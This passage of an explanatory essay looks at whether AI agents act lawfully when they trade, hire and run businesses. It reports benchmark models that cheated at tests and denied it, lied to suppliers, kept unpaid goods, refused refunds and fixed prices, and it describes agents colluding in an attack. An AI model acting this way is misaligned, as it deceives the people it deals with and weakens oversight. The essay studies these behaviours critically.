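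Asking AI models about their conduct is an unreliable check on it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested on its hacking exercises tried to cheat at least sometimes. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### AIs that run shops

Business experiments are closer to the future that Barnett and Hanson describe, because the AI makes money by trading. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on its bank balance at the end. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* explains that suppliers in the simulation may try to cheat the model, deliver late or go out of business.

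The table gives balances averaged over six runs, taken from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct the table lists comes from the arena, a second version of the benchmark in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
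| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, took the prices it had paid, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged the lower prices.

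Astra, the most profitable model, was also the only one in the table that never lied. This fits Hanson's view that AIs can do well within the law, but it doesn't show that honesty made Astra more profitable, since Astra may be better at business. A fairer test would compare honest and dishonest versions of the same model.

Opus 5's conduct gives more support to Barnett's critic, who argued that AIs would break laws when they expected to get away with it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. In one run it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. The simulation had no police or courts and rewarded only money, so it can't show how Opus 5 would respond to an enforced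 law.

Opus 5 was also an unreliable partner in these schemes, breaking 11 truces with its rivals. The agents in the Hugging Face attack made sacrifices for one another, but they all gained from a cheat that worked on every task, whereas each model in the arena gained by taking the others' customers. Whether AIs collude may therefore depend heavily on how their developers reward them. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times, so developers may be able to change such behaviour quickly, unless the newer model was just better at recognising a test.

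Competition also reduced what the AIs earned. GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $10,530 in the arena, 27 per cent less than when it ran the only machine. Running the model for the simulated year cost $104. If real shops were this profitable, competition between copies of the model would probably remove most of the profit, as in the earlier example of the AI accountant.

Real shops have been much harder for AIs to run. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office as a first test of whether AIs can manage and acquire economic resources. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that they ruined the business by ordering things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

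Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AIs think up and launch their own businesses. The 15 it lists, which include a translation service and a seller of funeral programmes, have together made 12 sales and lost $2,742. So far there is little evidence that AIs can build a fortune on their own, as the lawful path to AI wealth requires. But new businesses often lose money at first, and a better model might do much better.

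### Authority that people hand over

An AI can gain authority without making money. In 2026 Andon Labs rented a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says Mona received the lease, a budget and full operational authority. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

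At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, another AI agent hired two full-time workers. The company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. So the AI makes decisions about their jobs while a company signs the contracts, as in the earlier examples of control without ownership. But Andon Labs set up these businesses to see what AIs would do, and it can take back control at any time. The businesses show that this arrangement is possible, but they are little evidence of how many ordinary employers would choose it.

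The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a more telling case, because the investigators had not set out to test what happens when people delegate. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records to study, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues say they had to rely substantially on the agents.

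The investigators used AI agents to read the records, although they knew the risks. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed if the agents had lied. The investigators still think that without AI, the same investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

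Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure. AIs had produced more activity than people could check, so people needed other AIs to check it. The investigators delegated by choice and for good reasons. But they also read some of the records themselves, corrected errors and published a list of what they could not verify. People kept the final say in this case, though they had to take much of the evidence on trust.
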